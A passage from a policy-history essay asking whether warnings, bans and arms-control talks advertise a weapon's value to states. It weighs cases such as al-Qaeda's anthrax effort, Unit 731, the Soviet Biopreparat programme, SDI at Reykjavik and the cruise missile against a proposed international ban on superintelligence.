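The effort did not get far, and Leitenberg calls the work "incompetent in the extreme". Al-Qaeda recruited a Pakistani microbiologist, Abdur Rauf Ahmed, who reported that he had failed to obtain either a disease-causing strain of anthrax or the vaccines, and complained about the lack of money. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. Ahmed's successor, Yazid Sufaat, had a bachelor's degree and worked at a laboratory in Kandahar until the American-led intervention of October 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon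 it.

Harmouch disagrees, writing that al-Qaeda did obtain anthrax strains and that only the invasion stopped it. A US commission also concluded in 2005 that the programme had been more advanced than intelligence agencies had believed, although it acknowledged doubts about some of the reporting it relied on. Leitenberg thinks the group did not have a dangerous strain. Neither writer is neutral, since Harmouch runs a security consultancy and wants more counterterrorism work, and Leitenberg was attacking the cost of American biodefence. The letters in which Rauf Ahmed reported his own failure support Leitenberg's view, at least for the period up to 2000.

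An advertising effect requires only a rise in interest or investment, so even a failed programme counts as one. But the effect here was small, since the programme involved a few thousand dollars and two scientists, neither of whom produced a weapon.

### How far a state resembles al-Qaeda

Other governments learned much less from American warnings about biological weapons than al-Zawahiri did. France had begun a biological weapons programme in the early 1920s and the Soviet Union in 1928, and by the 1990s any serious defence ministry knew what such weapons were. If the warnings had attracted states to these weapons too, the number of state programmes should have grown while the warnings were most intense.

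Leitenberg concludes that the number of offensive biological weapons programmes stayed roughly flat before it fell, and that earlier US counts were too high. US officials counted four programmes in 1972, ten by 1989, twelve in 1997 and thirteen in 2001, but only six by 2008. By then, American intelligence agencies had also become much less certain about those that remained. Leitenberg later concedes in *Biological Weapons* that outsiders know virtually nothing about what countries such as North Korea and Iran may have been doing. The record therefore shows no sign that warnings about biological weapons led states to start programmes, but a secret programme could have escaped notice.

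Only the US government visibly reacted to American warnings. Its biodefence budget doubled from about $440 million in fiscal year 1997 to $880 million in 2001. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that killed five people that autumn, Congress raised it to about $4 billion a year. Years of warnings may explain some of the doubling, but the attacks had a far larger effect within months.

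This money was for defence, but Leitenberg argues that it also spread expertise in biological weapons around the country. The FBI concluded that the sender of the anthrax letters was a scientist who had spent 27 years at the US Army's biodefence institute. A government alarmed by talk of superintelligence might likewise pay for defensive research that brings it closer to building one.

States also have more to fear from a dangerous technology than al-Qaeda did. Al-Zawahiri listed the destructive power of germs and the difficulty of defending against them as points in their favour. For a government, which has a territory and a population to lose, these are partly reasons not to build. In the earlier formula, al-Qaeda put a very low value on L, the loss if things went wrong. It could also start cheaply, once two men decided to. The warnings it heard stressed how easy the weapons were to make,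 whereas a state that becomes curious about superintelligence still needs chips, engineers and a lot of money.

On the other hand, al-Qaeda failed because it lacked skill and money, and the states most able to build superintelligence have both. If a warning steered one of them toward building it, that state could spend far more than the $4,000 al-Qaeda budgeted. The memo is therefore fairly good evidence that a public warning can reach a hostile leader and direct his attention, but poor evidence about how a state would weigh the danger or how much it would spend.

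States watch their rivals for hints of what matters. In his talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025), Mark Beall recalled watching President Xi Jinping's New Year's Day speech from his Pentagon office in 2018. *The Master Algorithm*, a popular book on machine learning, was on the shelf behind Xi. According to Beall, Defense Department leaders took this as a very clear sign of the stakes. Officials who draw that conclusion from a book on a shelf are unlikely to miss a foreign government's call to ban superintelligence.

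### Silence and private warnings

Trying to hide a technology can advertise it, just as warnings can. Bostrom notes that an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a British intelligence officer's rather dull memoir, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov and a colleague discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously. Early in 1942, while serving as an air force lieutenant, Flyorov visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded to the discovery. He found no response, and he noticed that American and British papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from the journals, along with the names of the leading researchers. He inferred that those researchers were secretly working on a bomb, and in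 April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. In September the Soviet leadership ordered uranium research to resume.

The missing papers probably contributed to the Soviet bomb programme, though people often credit them with starting it. Soviet spies had been sending reports on British bomb research since the autumn of 1941, and those reports were much better evidence than missing papers. Most readers would also not have noticed that anything was missing. Flyorov did because he had published on the subject himself and knew which papers ought to have been there.

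Going silent on a subject gives something away only if others were following the discussion. Foreign officials would have noticed nothing if campaigners had never mentioned superintelligence to governments, but they might wonder why if all the campaigners stopped now, after tens of thousands of people have signed the Statement.

Even a private warning can start a government programme. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to keep their fission results secret. That summer he drafted a letter to President Roosevelt for Albert Einstein to sign. The letter, dated 2 August, warned that a chain reaction in uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. The economist Alexander Sachs delivered it in October, and Roosevelt set up an advisory committee, which soon approved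 $6,000 for experiments.

But the letter was very different from a call for a ban, because Einstein and Szilard asked the government to speed up research. The danger they described was a German bomb, and an American bomb looked like an answer to it. They gave Roosevelt reasons to think a bomb could be decisive and a rival might build one, but no reason to think the United States would be unable to control its own. In the earlier model, each of these makes building more attractive.

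The programme also stayed small for two years. The full American effort came after a British report concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. This fits Emery-Xu and colleagues' account that evidence the weapon would work led to the funding. The letter got a president's attention and a few thousand dollars, and Cohen's bag of sugar may have had a similar effect on al-Zawahiri.

Keeping a warning private stops third parties from hearing it but does not control what the recipient concludes. A confidential briefing about a rival's progress toward superintelligence could easily do more to lead a government to start its own programme than a public petition to ban superintelligence.

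### AI safety's silence toward governments

For years, many people who worried about advanced AI avoided raising it with officials. Beall told an audience in Washington in May 2025 that many people, including some in the room, had until recently believed it was dangerous to discuss AGI with officials there because it was an "info hazard" that might speed up the risks they feared. He considers this an unfortunate choice and said that, as a result, many in Washington were unaware that AGI could arrive soon or discounted the possibility.

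Beall's testimony is good evidence that people held this belief, since he was speaking to some of the people he described, and posts on AI safety forums express the same worry. It is weaker evidence that their silence kept Washington ignorant. Beall named nobody, gave no dates and wanted his listeners to take jobs in government, so he had a reason to stress the harm their absence had done. Al-Zawahiri's memo is better evidence of cause and effect, because he was privately describing his own side's thinking at the time. But neither man could know what would have happened otherwise. Al-Qaeda might have noticed biological weapons without American help, and officials might have ignored the AI researchers even if they had spoken up.

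The silence was also only partial. The book *Superintelligence* was a bestseller in 2014, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates spoke publicly about the danger. Forum users later wondered why governments seemed untroubled by companies that openly said they were building AGI, and a common explanation was that officials took such statements for marketing. States did not visibly rush to build AGI after years of public warnings, which counts against a strong advertising effect, at least while the technology still seemed far-fetched.

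When one forum writer posted about AI arms races, a commenter replied that they might not want the idea too widely known. The writer had already had two private conversations about whether to publish, and thought telling governments might help curb reckless development, but wanted careful agreement before anyone tried. An essay from March 2025 distinguished two messages: that AGI would be powerful for whoever controlled it, and that it might escape control. Its author could not decide whether to encourage government control, expecting it to mean fewer projects, and so fewer chances of disaster, but a more hostile race between countries. Another participant thought campaigning for a pause would matter little compared with the sudden existence of ChatGPT. These were guesses by people with no special knowledge of governments, and several of them said so.

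In 2017 the risk researcher Seth Baum warned against describing strong AI as a winner-takes-all race, because that makes a supposedly dangerous technology look desirable and encourages more groups to join in. He preferred to describe it as a reckless pursuit that would quite likely kill its builders.

Baum was writing about AI developers and had no evidence on how states respond, but current arguments differ in how well they fit his advice. Sobel's claim that superintelligence would not be a weapon a country could wield fits it closely. *The Manhattan Trap* argues for restraint, but it starts from the premise that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, so it runs the risk he warned about. As in the earlier model, his preferred message has less effect on a government that expects its rival to build superintelligence anyway.

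The main argument against silence is that other people kept talking about superintelligence. AI companies had strong reasons to tell governments how powerful their products would become, and some reason to play down how hard they would be to control. If the people most worried about control stayed away, officials heard mainly the companies' account. In the earlier worked example, the government that heard this kind of account was the one that went ahead and built superintelligence. If officials were going to hear about its power anyway, silence withheld only the warning about control, which might have deterred them.

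Warning officials about the dangers of superintelligence does not guarantee that they will take in the warning. In his talk, Beall said that AGI could bring "decisive and potentially permanent strategic advantage", but also that no army could defeat a superintelligence that had escaped human control. He called for a treaty with China, for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) funded on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and for a military twice as lethal at half the cost. He also wanted the government to consider nationalising AGI development. Officials could find support in the talk for whichever they already wanted, negotiations or a bigger budget.

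## Cases in which a ban or arms control talks may have raised interest

Governments have banned or negotiated over weapons many times, and in some cases a weapons programme grew afterwards. Four of those cases bear on the worry that prohibiting superintelligence would advertise its strategic value. Two involve biological weapons, one missile defence and one the cruise missile. In all four, the weapon already had supporters inside the government, so it is hard to tell how much the ban or the talks added to interest in it.

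### Shiro Ishii and the Geneva Protocol

Historians tell a story that Shiro Ishii, a Japanese army doctor, reasoned that biological weapons must work because otherwise nobody would have banned them. Ishii founded Unit 731, which developed biological weapons in occupied Manchuria and killed an estimated 3,000 prisoners at its main site. His supposed reasoning closely matches the worry that prohibiting superintelligence could advertise its strategic value to states.

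Diplomats signed the Geneva Protocol on 17 June 1925, after a League of Nations conference on the arms trade. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, explains that it banned the use in war of poison gas and "bacteriological methods of warfare" but let countries develop, make and store both. A country attacked with them could lawfully reply in kind. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025) describes it as, in effect, little more than an agreement not to use these weapons first. Japan signed the Protocol but did not ratify it until 1970.

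Dyson's doctoral thesis, *Unit 731 & the American Cover Up* (2022), gives the fullest version of the story. In 1928, just after finishing his doctorate at Kyoto, Ishii came across a paper on the Protocol and biological warfare by a physician called Harada, which other Japanese doctors and scientists had largely ignored. He then toured Europe and North America to find out what other countries were doing. When he returned in 1930, he told the War Ministry that biological warfare "must possess distinct possibilities; otherwise, it would not have been outlawed". According to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, he read the Japanese delegation's report on the Protocol, which may be the same document as Harada's paper.

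The evidence for this is thin. Dyson takes the Harada paper from *Factories of Death*, a history that Sheldon Harris published in the mid-1990s, and the quotation from a 2012 book by Mark Felton. He cites no document from the time for either, and the earlier of the two books appeared more than sixty years after Ishii is supposed to have read the paper. Tsuneishi (2005), in *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program*, gives the story one sentence, which begins "It is said". His caution deserves considerable weight because he is Japan's leading specialist on the subject and has spent thirty years in the archives.

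Better evidence of Ishii's reasons may not exist. The Japanese army destroyed many of the unit's files when it surrendered, and Ishii never had to explain himself in court because American officials gave him immunity from prosecution in exchange for his research data.

The dates also conflict. Harris writes in *Japanese Biomedical Experimentation During the World-War-II Era* that by 1926 Ishii was already convinced that biological weapons were the weapons of the future. If so, a paper he found in 1928 cannot have convinced him, though it could have given him a useful argument. Tsuneishi's account avoids this problem because in it the signing of the Protocol in 1925 convinced him. Ishii may have begun lobbying for biological weapons research that year. He could have been reacting to the news from Geneva, but he was also an ambitious bacteriologist who had recently returned to university and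 wanted a bigger job than treating soldiers.

Harris puts more weight on ambition and politics. In explaining how Ishii came to work on biological weapons, he describes an ultranationalist who wanted Japan to lead Asia and hoped to advance his own career, and he does not mention the Protocol. Ishii belonged to several of the secret societies that influenced the army. When drunk, he also complained loudly about how high a doctor could rise in the service.

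Whatever persuaded Ishii, he still had to persuade the army, which at first preferred weapons it knew. Dyson thinks officers first started to come round because germs would be much cheaper than troops and guns. Their use would also be easy to deny, and Ishii warned that Japan would fall behind other countries. Apart from the French and Soviet programmes, there was little foreign work to fall behind. Britain did not set up a programme until 1936, and the United States did not until 1943.

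Ishii also had two powerful supporters, the senior army doctor Koizumi Chikahiko and Araki Sadao, who became war minister. Koizumi had studied chemical warfare since 1918, and became keener on it after nearly dying in a chlorine accident in his own laboratory. Japan's seizure of Manchuria in 1931 and 1932 then gave Ishii a place to work in secret. He began there in 1932 with 300 men and 200,000 yen. By the end of 1939, according to Tsuneishi, his network had a staff of 10,045.

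Ishii seems to have used the ban more as a sales pitch than as a motive, mainly because the quotation presents the reasoning as something he told his superiors. Even a general who knew no bacteriology could have followed it. If the argument helped to win funding, the ban still had an advertising effect, because it raised Japan's investment even if Ishii had made up his own mind years earlier. But the army had so many other reasons to agree that it might well have done so without the treaty. The story is plausible but poorly documented, and at best it shows that the Protocol contributed to the decision.

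The Protocol's ban on germ warfare was also a poor basis for inferring that germ weapons were valuable. The scientists whom the League consulted in 1923 and 1924 regarded germ warfare as a future possibility, not an immediate threat. The Protocol covered it because Poland asked. According to Zanders, the Polish general Kazimierz Sosnkowski proposed adding germ warfare to an American amendment on gas. His country had just lived through typhus, cholera and influenza and was afraid of the Soviet Union. Later drafts left germ warfare out more than once. On 8 June 1925 Sosnkowski made an impassioned speech, and nobody objected to putting it back.

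A Polish newspaper article from 2020 suggests that Poland had intelligence about Soviet experiments and shared it with the Americans, but the details remain unknown. Even if that is right, the delegates had no proof that the weapons worked. Agreeing to the Polish request required very little of them, and they would probably have agreed whether or not germs had any military value. The ratio described in the earlier worked example was therefore close to 1 here, and Ishii should have learned almost nothing from their agreement.

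His own results supported this. In February 1941 he admitted to a superior that deliberately spreading disease was not as easy "as I once thought". The following year, during a campaign in Zhejiang, Japanese troops entered an area their own side had contaminated. More than 10,000 fell ill and at least 1,700 died, and Tsuneishi reports that the general staff then lost all confidence in biological weapons. Although the programme rested on a mistake, it had also killed thousands of Chinese civilians by the end of the war.

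The case differs from a ban on superintelligence in two ways that limit the comparison. The Protocol condemned gas and germs as uncivilised but didn't warn that they would harm the army that used them, as campaigners say superintelligence would harm its users. Its text therefore gave an officer in 1930 no argument against Ishii's conclusion. The Protocol also left development legal, so Ishii could cite the ban in favour of a programme without asking anyone to break it. An official who made the same argument from a ban on developing superintelligence would be proposing a violation from the start.

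### The Soviet programme after 1972

The Biological Weapons Convention closed the gap that Ishii had used by banning the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed on the first day, 10 April 1972. Within about two years, its leaders had approved a large new weapons programme and set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines.

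The expansion itself is well established. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992, and that year President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the work had continued in breach of the convention. The whole Soviet effort may have employed 60,000 people at its height. The fullest history is *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) by Raymond Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg.

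The ban probably did little to change the Soviet leaders' estimate of biological weapons, although the order of events suggests that it attracted them to the weapons. Their government had run a biological weapons programme since the 1920s, and its own diplomats had helped to write the ban. No Soviet official is known to have argued, as Ishii supposedly did, that the weapons must be valuable because other countries wanted to forbid them.

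Soviet scientists had their own reasons to want a weapons programme. Under Stalin and Khrushchev, the state had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and Soviet biology had fallen decades behind. Around 1970, Western laboratories were learning to manipulate genes. Leitenberg and Zilinskas write that the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov and a few colleagues persuaded military and party leaders that the new biology could lead to new weapons. The military was one of the few patrons with enough money to rebuild the field, and some of the scientists may have cared more about the laboratories than the weapons.

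This lobbying explains the timing at least as well as the treaty does, and unlike the treaty, it also explains why the new programme concentrated on genetics. Ovchinnikov, like Ishii, was an ambitious scientist who won military funding by telling generals that foreigners were getting ahead.

Many people in the Soviet programme also assumed that the Americans were cheating. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but Alibek wrote in his memoir, *Biohazard*, that he and his colleagues did not believe him and thought the United States had merely hidden its programme better. Alibek joined only in 1975, so his memoir is good evidence of what people inside the programme believed but poor evidence of why the leadership started it. As in the earlier table, a leader who was sure that the rival was building such weapons would have had little reason to stop.

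American intelligence may have encouraged the suspicion. During the Cold War it used double agents to feed the Soviet Union false reports about American chemical weapons. In 2000 Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and arms control specialist, described a similar operation that had led Moscow to think the United States had a secret biological programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas devote a chapter to the subject. If the false reports continued past 1969, they would have given Soviet leaders what looked like direct evidence that Nixon was lying, far more persuasive than anything they could read into a treaty. But the Soviet files that could show how leaders used the reports are closed, and nobody has established that the operation changed the decision.

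The treaty could still have raised interest in the weapons without advertising their value. If the Americans really were giving up theirs, the Soviet Union could become the only superpower with any by secretly keeping its own. Cheating on a ban is more rewarding when rivals obey it, and fairly safe when there are no inspections. Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, recalled that the military disliked the idea of a convention, while the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, wanted one for propaganda. By his account, the generals said to go ahead and sign, because without international controls nobody would know what they did.

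Shevchenko's account has the drawbacks of any defector's memoir, but it is one of the few descriptions of how Soviet officials discussed the convention while it was under negotiation. The generals he describes wanted to carry on as before and saw no reason why signing the treaty should stop them. The treaty does not seem to have aroused their interest.

Disbelief and opportunity conflict as explanations, since a leader who thought the Americans were cheating could not also expect to have the only weapons, though different officials may have believed different things. Either way, the case is good evidence that a state can expand a programme in defiance of a ban it has signed, but weak evidence that the ban led it to value the weapon. For superintelligence, this suggests that a state's interest in building depends much more on how far it trusts other states to comply than on whether a ban exists.

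### Missile defence at Reykjavik

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme meant to produce a shield against nuclear missiles. Many American scientists doubted it could work. The Soviet leadership objected strongly and made limits on SDI a condition for cutting nuclear weapons.

The dispute prevented an arms agreement at the Reykjavik summit on 11 and 12 October 1986. Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, came close to agreeing to eliminate huge numbers of nuclear weapons within ten years. But Gorbachev insisted that the United States confine its work on space-based defences to the laboratory for those ten years, and Reagan refused.

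To anyone inclined to believe in missile defence, the Soviet position looked like evidence that it could work. Gorbachev had been willing to give up a great deal to stop a system that American critics called a fantasy, and he let the whole package fail over this demand. Unlike a petition, the demand came from a government with its own missile experts and a strong incentive to judge correctly. The case resembles the earlier example of a call from a trailing state, where the advertising effect was strongest.

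The public record supports the claim that American officials took Soviet pressure against the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) as a sign of the programme's value. In his televised address on 13 October 1986, Reagan asked why the Soviets were so adamant that America remain vulnerable to their missiles. He credited SDI with bringing them back to the negotiating table and called it an insurance policy in case they broke their promises. George Shultz, his secretary of state, called it the ultimate bargaining chip in his memoirs.

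It is less clear who SDI was valuable to, and for what. Shultz meant that it was useful because it frightened the Soviet Union, which it would have done even if the shield never worked. Reagan thought it would one day protect people. A Soviet demand to stop the research was evidence for Shultz's claim but much weaker evidence for Reagan's, because Soviet planners had to worry about a system that only might work, or that might lead to other space weapons. Officials who wanted the programme had no reason to separate the two claims when they defended it in public.

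Reykjavik also probably didn't change anyone's mind. Reagan had announced the programme three and a half years earlier because he had long disliked relying on nuclear retaliation, and he had already refused to trade it away at Geneva in 1985. His address defended a decision he had just made to an audience that wanted to know why he had come home without a deal. A private memo in which a sceptical official changed his view because of the Soviet demand would be much better evidence, but standard accounts don't include one.

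The budget also shows little sign that the Soviet demand at Reykjavik persuaded Congress that missile defence was a decisive technology. SDI funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 1985 and 1986, to about $2.8 billion, before the summit. It rose to about $3.3 billion in 1987 and $3.6 billion in 1988, the first budget that Congress settled entirely after the summit, and then levelled off. In both 1987 and 1988, Congress gave the administration far less than it had asked for.

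Gorbachev's demand for limits may have had one real effect, making the American programme harder to limit. Reagan had turned down a historic agreement in order to protect the programme, so accepting the same limits later would have been embarrassing. In 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting on them as a condition for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and the two leaders signed that treaty in December. The programme's funding fell after the Cold War ended, but by then the enemy it was meant to stop was also gone, so the decline is weak evidence of whether Soviet pressure had been sustaining it.

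Reykjavik is decent evidence that a rival's demand for limits strengthens belief in a programme's value, at least the belief officials express in public, but poor evidence that it leads to extra effort. It suggests that such a demand gives the programme's supporters a good argument, though in this case they already had the president's support.

### The cruise missile as bargaining chip

Of the four cases, the cruise missile best supports the claim that arms control talks can lead to a weapon. American officials funded the missile partly because they were negotiating, so the case does not depend on anyone having inferred something from a ban. When the time came to trade the missile away, the officials could not.

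A bargaining chip is a weapon programme that a government starts or keeps so that it can give it up in exchange for concessions. *The Bargaining Chip and SALT* (1977), by the political scientists Robert Bresler and Robert Gray, examines how American officials used such chips in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union. It argues that the tactic tended to feed the arms competition that the talks were supposed to restrain. A chip is useful in a negotiation only if the other side believes the country means to build the weapon. Officials therefore have to fund the programme and defend it before Congress on its military merits, and after a few years it has contractors, officers and legislators who want to keep it.

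The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first SALT agreements in May 1972. The agreements did not limit long-range cruise missiles, and a few weeks later the US defense secretary, Melvin Laird, asked Congress for money to start developing a strategic cruise missile that submarines could launch. He tied his support for the agreements to a package of new weapons that included this missile, and said the package would protect American security and strengthen the country's position in the next round of talks. This is unusually direct evidence that arms control talks raised interest in a weapon, because Laird himself gave the talks as a reason for funding it.

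The cruise missile had little support in the military. The Air Force worried that it would weaken the case for a new bomber, and the Navy had other uses for its money and its submarines. In 1973 the Pentagon was considering dropping the long-range version. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wanted something to trade in the second round of arms control talks, so he asked the Pentagon to keep the programme going, and it did.

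Kissinger soon found it hard to trade the cruise missile away. After President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed on the outline of a new treaty at Vladivostok in November 1974, the two sides argued over whether it covered cruise missiles. In January 1976 Kissinger went to Moscow with proposals that would have restricted them. The defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed the emerging deal, and Ford did not pursue it. The journalist Strobe Talbott later reported Kissinger's complaint that the "geniuses" at the Pentagon now thought the missile could cure cancer and the common cold.

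Bresler and Gray wrote while the missile was still in development, and later events mostly support their argument. President Jimmy Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977 and relied on air-launched cruise missiles instead, which made these even harder to give up. The second SALT treaty, which he signed in 1979, capped the number each bomber could carry but let the programme continue. The Air Force eventually bought more than 1,700 of the missiles.

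Much of this has other explanations. Smaller engines and better guidance had made the missile cheap and accurate, and some version of it would probably have attracted buyers eventually. Election-year politics also contributed to the failure of the 1976 deal, because Ford faced a challenge from Reagan, who attacked him for being soft on Moscow. And "could not trade it away" is a little too strong. The United States deployed a ground-launched version in Europe in 1983, and the treaty of December 1987 eliminated it along with the other land-based intermediate-range missiles. The missile did serve as a bargaining chip in that case, but only after the United States had built and deployed it.

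Even so, the link between the talks and the programme is stronger here than in any of the other cases. In 1973 the programme had little money and only lukewarm support from the services, and Kissinger intervened because of the negotiations. Robert Art and Stephen Ockenga, who traced the missile's domestic politics in a 1981 Brookings Institution volume, also found that civilian leaders had repeatedly kept it alive. Without Kissinger's request, the long-range missile might have been cancelled or at least delayed by several years.

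The cruise missile case fits the definition of an advertising effect, since arms control talks led to investment, but it differs from the feared case in which a ban reveals a technology's importance. Kissinger valued this missile because the Soviets might make concessions to limit it, not because the talks had taught him that cruise missiles were valuable in war. The military became enthusiastic later, as the missile improved and the officers who would use it got to know it.

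A public petition is unlikely to lead a government to start a superintelligence programme as a bargaining chip, because it offers nothing in return for giving the programme up. Serious negotiations might, because a government that expects them and has no large programme could decide that it needs one to be taken seriously. ControlAI's draft bill would rule this out for Britain, since its ban would also bind the state. Other countries in the talks would be under no such restriction until they signed an agreement.

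### What the four cases share

In each of these cases, the ban or the talks provided an argument, an opening or a use for a programme that somebody inside the government already wanted or was already funding. They did not introduce any government to a weapon it had never considered. Ishii may have been convinced before he read the Harada paper, the Soviet programme was more than forty years old, and Reagan had made missile defence his own project. The cruise missile came closest to depending on the talks, but the idea was already old.

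The people who argued "they want to ban it, so it must work" also tended to gain from the programme. A ministry should discount this argument when it comes from the head of a laboratory, much as it would discount the laboratory's cost estimates. The Japanese army does not seem to have done so, but the US Congress was more sceptical.

The makers of the four weapons did not think they might lose control of them in the way campaigners fear with superintelligence. Germ weapons came closest, and the Japanese general staff lost its enthusiasm for them when Japanese soldiers began dying from them. The cases therefore show what can happen when a ban or negotiation draws attention to a weapon's value, but they offer little evidence about one that also gives the owner a reason to fear the weapon.

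A more basic problem is that each case is in the sample because a programme followed. Suppose each state has a 10% chance of expanding some weapons programme over a decade, and a ban cuts this to 5%. If 100 states accept the ban, about five will still expand their programmes. A historian who collects those five cases will find that a ban preceded every expansion, and may well find an official who mentioned it. The collection will omit the five or so states that the ban held back, because they did not expand their programmes.

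The Geneva Protocol shows why it matters to count cases in which a ban did not raise interest. Thirty-eight states had signed it by the time it came into general force in 1928, and Ishii is the only official in any of them who is well known for treating the ban as a reason to pursue the weapons. Several other countries started biological weapons programmes before or during the Second World War, but fear of a rival usually explains them better. Britain began planning its own in 1936 after intelligence reports that Germany was developing such weapons. Zanders thinks the Protocol also made offensive programmes harder to fund, because governments had already announced that they would not use the weapons first. Arms control talks can also lead to limits on a weapon used as a bargaining chip. The United States used its Safeguard missile defence system this way in the first SALT talks, and the resulting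 treaty sharply limited such systems.

Secrecy biases the record in the other direction by hiding cases. The world learned about Unit 731 because Japan lost the war, and about Biopreparat because people defected and the Soviet Union collapsed. If a country secretly started a programme after reading about a ban and never had to open its archives, the case would be missing from the record. Officials also have little reason to write down that a treaty gave them the idea. Al-Zawahiri did write something of the kind, but only in a private message that a journalist happened to buy.

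## Cases in which a renunciation or ban may have lowered interest

All the cases in the previous section ended with a bigger weapons programme. In the cases in this section, governments lost interest in a weapon shortly after a ban or a renunciation. These cases have the opposite selection problem, since people remember them for the programmes that ended. But they show what governments and campaigners were saying about a weapon as its appeal faded, and most of it was very different from what campaigners now say about superintelligence.

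### Nixon and biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. The Army had spent 25 years building an arsenal of seven germs and toxins (poisons made by living things), and it destroyed the whole stockpile over the next three years.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who helped bring about the decision, thought the American programme itself advertised biological weapons. As a government consultant in 1963, he toured Fort Detrick, the Army's biological weapons centre, where a colonel showed him a building for making anthrax spores and said they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson recalls in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* that he soon saw why the United States should not want a "super cheap strategic weapon" to exist. He reasoned that nuclear weapons favoured America because hardly any other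 country could afford them, and that by perfecting a cheap alternative, America would be doing poorer countries' research for them.

Meselson argued against an American stockpile of germ weapons before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in April 1969, in testimony later published as *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*. He said that germs take days to make anyone ill and do not damage missiles, so a nuclear power attacked with anthrax could still retaliate in full. He called them "ridiculous weapons" for use between nuclear powers, and said that only poor countries without nuclear weapons could find them attractive as a strategic deterrent. An American stockpile, he argued, would add nothing useful to the country's deterrence and would stimulate interest in the weapons and weaken the barriers against them.

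According to this argument, the programme itself drew attention to the weapons, so ending it would remove that source of attention. But Meselson also told the senators that, with enough research, biological weapons might cover more ground than thermonuclear bombs of the same size. That claim could have made the weapons more attractive to an official from a poor country. Meselson told Statecraft that he wrote mostly for private circulation, because a warning might get someone interested in biological weapons who had never thought about them.

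Nixon's advisers used similar reasoning. According to the account Meselson gave Rezek, an editor at the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, they made two main points in their memorandum to the president. The United States had more reliable weapons than biological ones for all its major military needs, and it could not keep a biological programme while trying to stop others from acquiring one.

Nixon said publicly that biological weapons had unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences and might cause global epidemics. Jonathan Tucker, a historian of these weapons, calls these reasons "demonstrably false" in *Biological warfare*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. None of the germs in the American arsenal spread from person to person. In sea trials in 1964, a jet released a 32-mile-long cloud of bacteria that stayed infectious for more than 60 miles as it drifted.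 Tucker thinks Nixon was trying to persuade other countries that the weapons had little military use and were not worth the effort, a message Tucker considers misleading. He thinks Nixon probably also wanted to deflect criticism of the use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam.

The message was misleading about what biological weapons could do, but it was fairly accurate about their value to the United States. Meselson recalled that Fort Detrick had great trouble interesting any of the armed services in its products. A country with hydrogen bombs may have little use for another weapon that can kill a city's population.

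It is harder to say which governments believed Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. The Soviet Union did not, and expanded its own programme. France outlawed the weapons at home in 1972 but stayed out of the international convention until 1984. Tucker thinks many more states would probably have pursued them if the United States had kept its own. That is plausible, but he offers no example of a government that changed its mind. Official American counts of foreign programmes also rose for three decades afterwards, though Leitenberg may be right that they were inflated. Meselson told Rezek that no state had ever adopted biological weapons as its strategic deterrent. This could mean that the renunciation worked, or that poor countries were never very interested.

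The evidence against an advertising effect is somewhat better. Historians have not identified a government that pursued biological weapons because the US renunciation convinced it that they worked. Observers could see that Nixon was keeping his nuclear weapons, so they could naturally conclude that he was giving up something he did not need.

Nixon renounced toxins separately, in February 1970, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of using them. Meselson wrote a paper against keeping it that included a question from a *Washington Post* editorial: how could a president renounce nerve gas and accept botulism? Henry Kissinger later told Meselson that the section on the president's authority and credibility was the only part that mattered to Nixon. This account is second-hand and comes from the paper's own author. If it is right, Nixon gave up toxins mainly because keeping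 them would have looked bad, and he could do so easily because he cared little about them.

Meselson also passed on a story from a former Soviet negotiator about why even an unverified treaty can help. A committee is discussing whether to start a biological weapons programme, and most members are in favour. Then someone from the foreign ministry asks what will happen if other countries find out. Here an opponent of the programme uses the ban as an argument, whereas in Ishii's supposed pitch to the Japanese War Ministry an advocate did. Both stories are anecdotes, but in most such meetings both sides can probably draw arguments from a ban.

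### Blinding lasers

In the spring of 1995 Norinco, a Chinese arms company, showed a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines. Its sales leaflet listed injuring the eyes of enemy soldiers as a major use. The US Army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted device that the Army said could burn out a human retina from 3,000 feet. By October the Pentagon had cancelled the Army's device and an international conference in Vienna had adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind.

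In January 1995 the United States was the only country at a preparatory meeting to oppose any protocol on blinding lasers, according to Doswald-Beck's *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996). Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) reports that the Army awarded a $16.8 million contract for the first fifty weapons on 31 August. The next day the defense secretary, William Perry, announced that the Pentagon would prohibit lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently and would support negotiations against them. On 5 October, five weeks after awarding the contract, the Army received an order to stop the programme.

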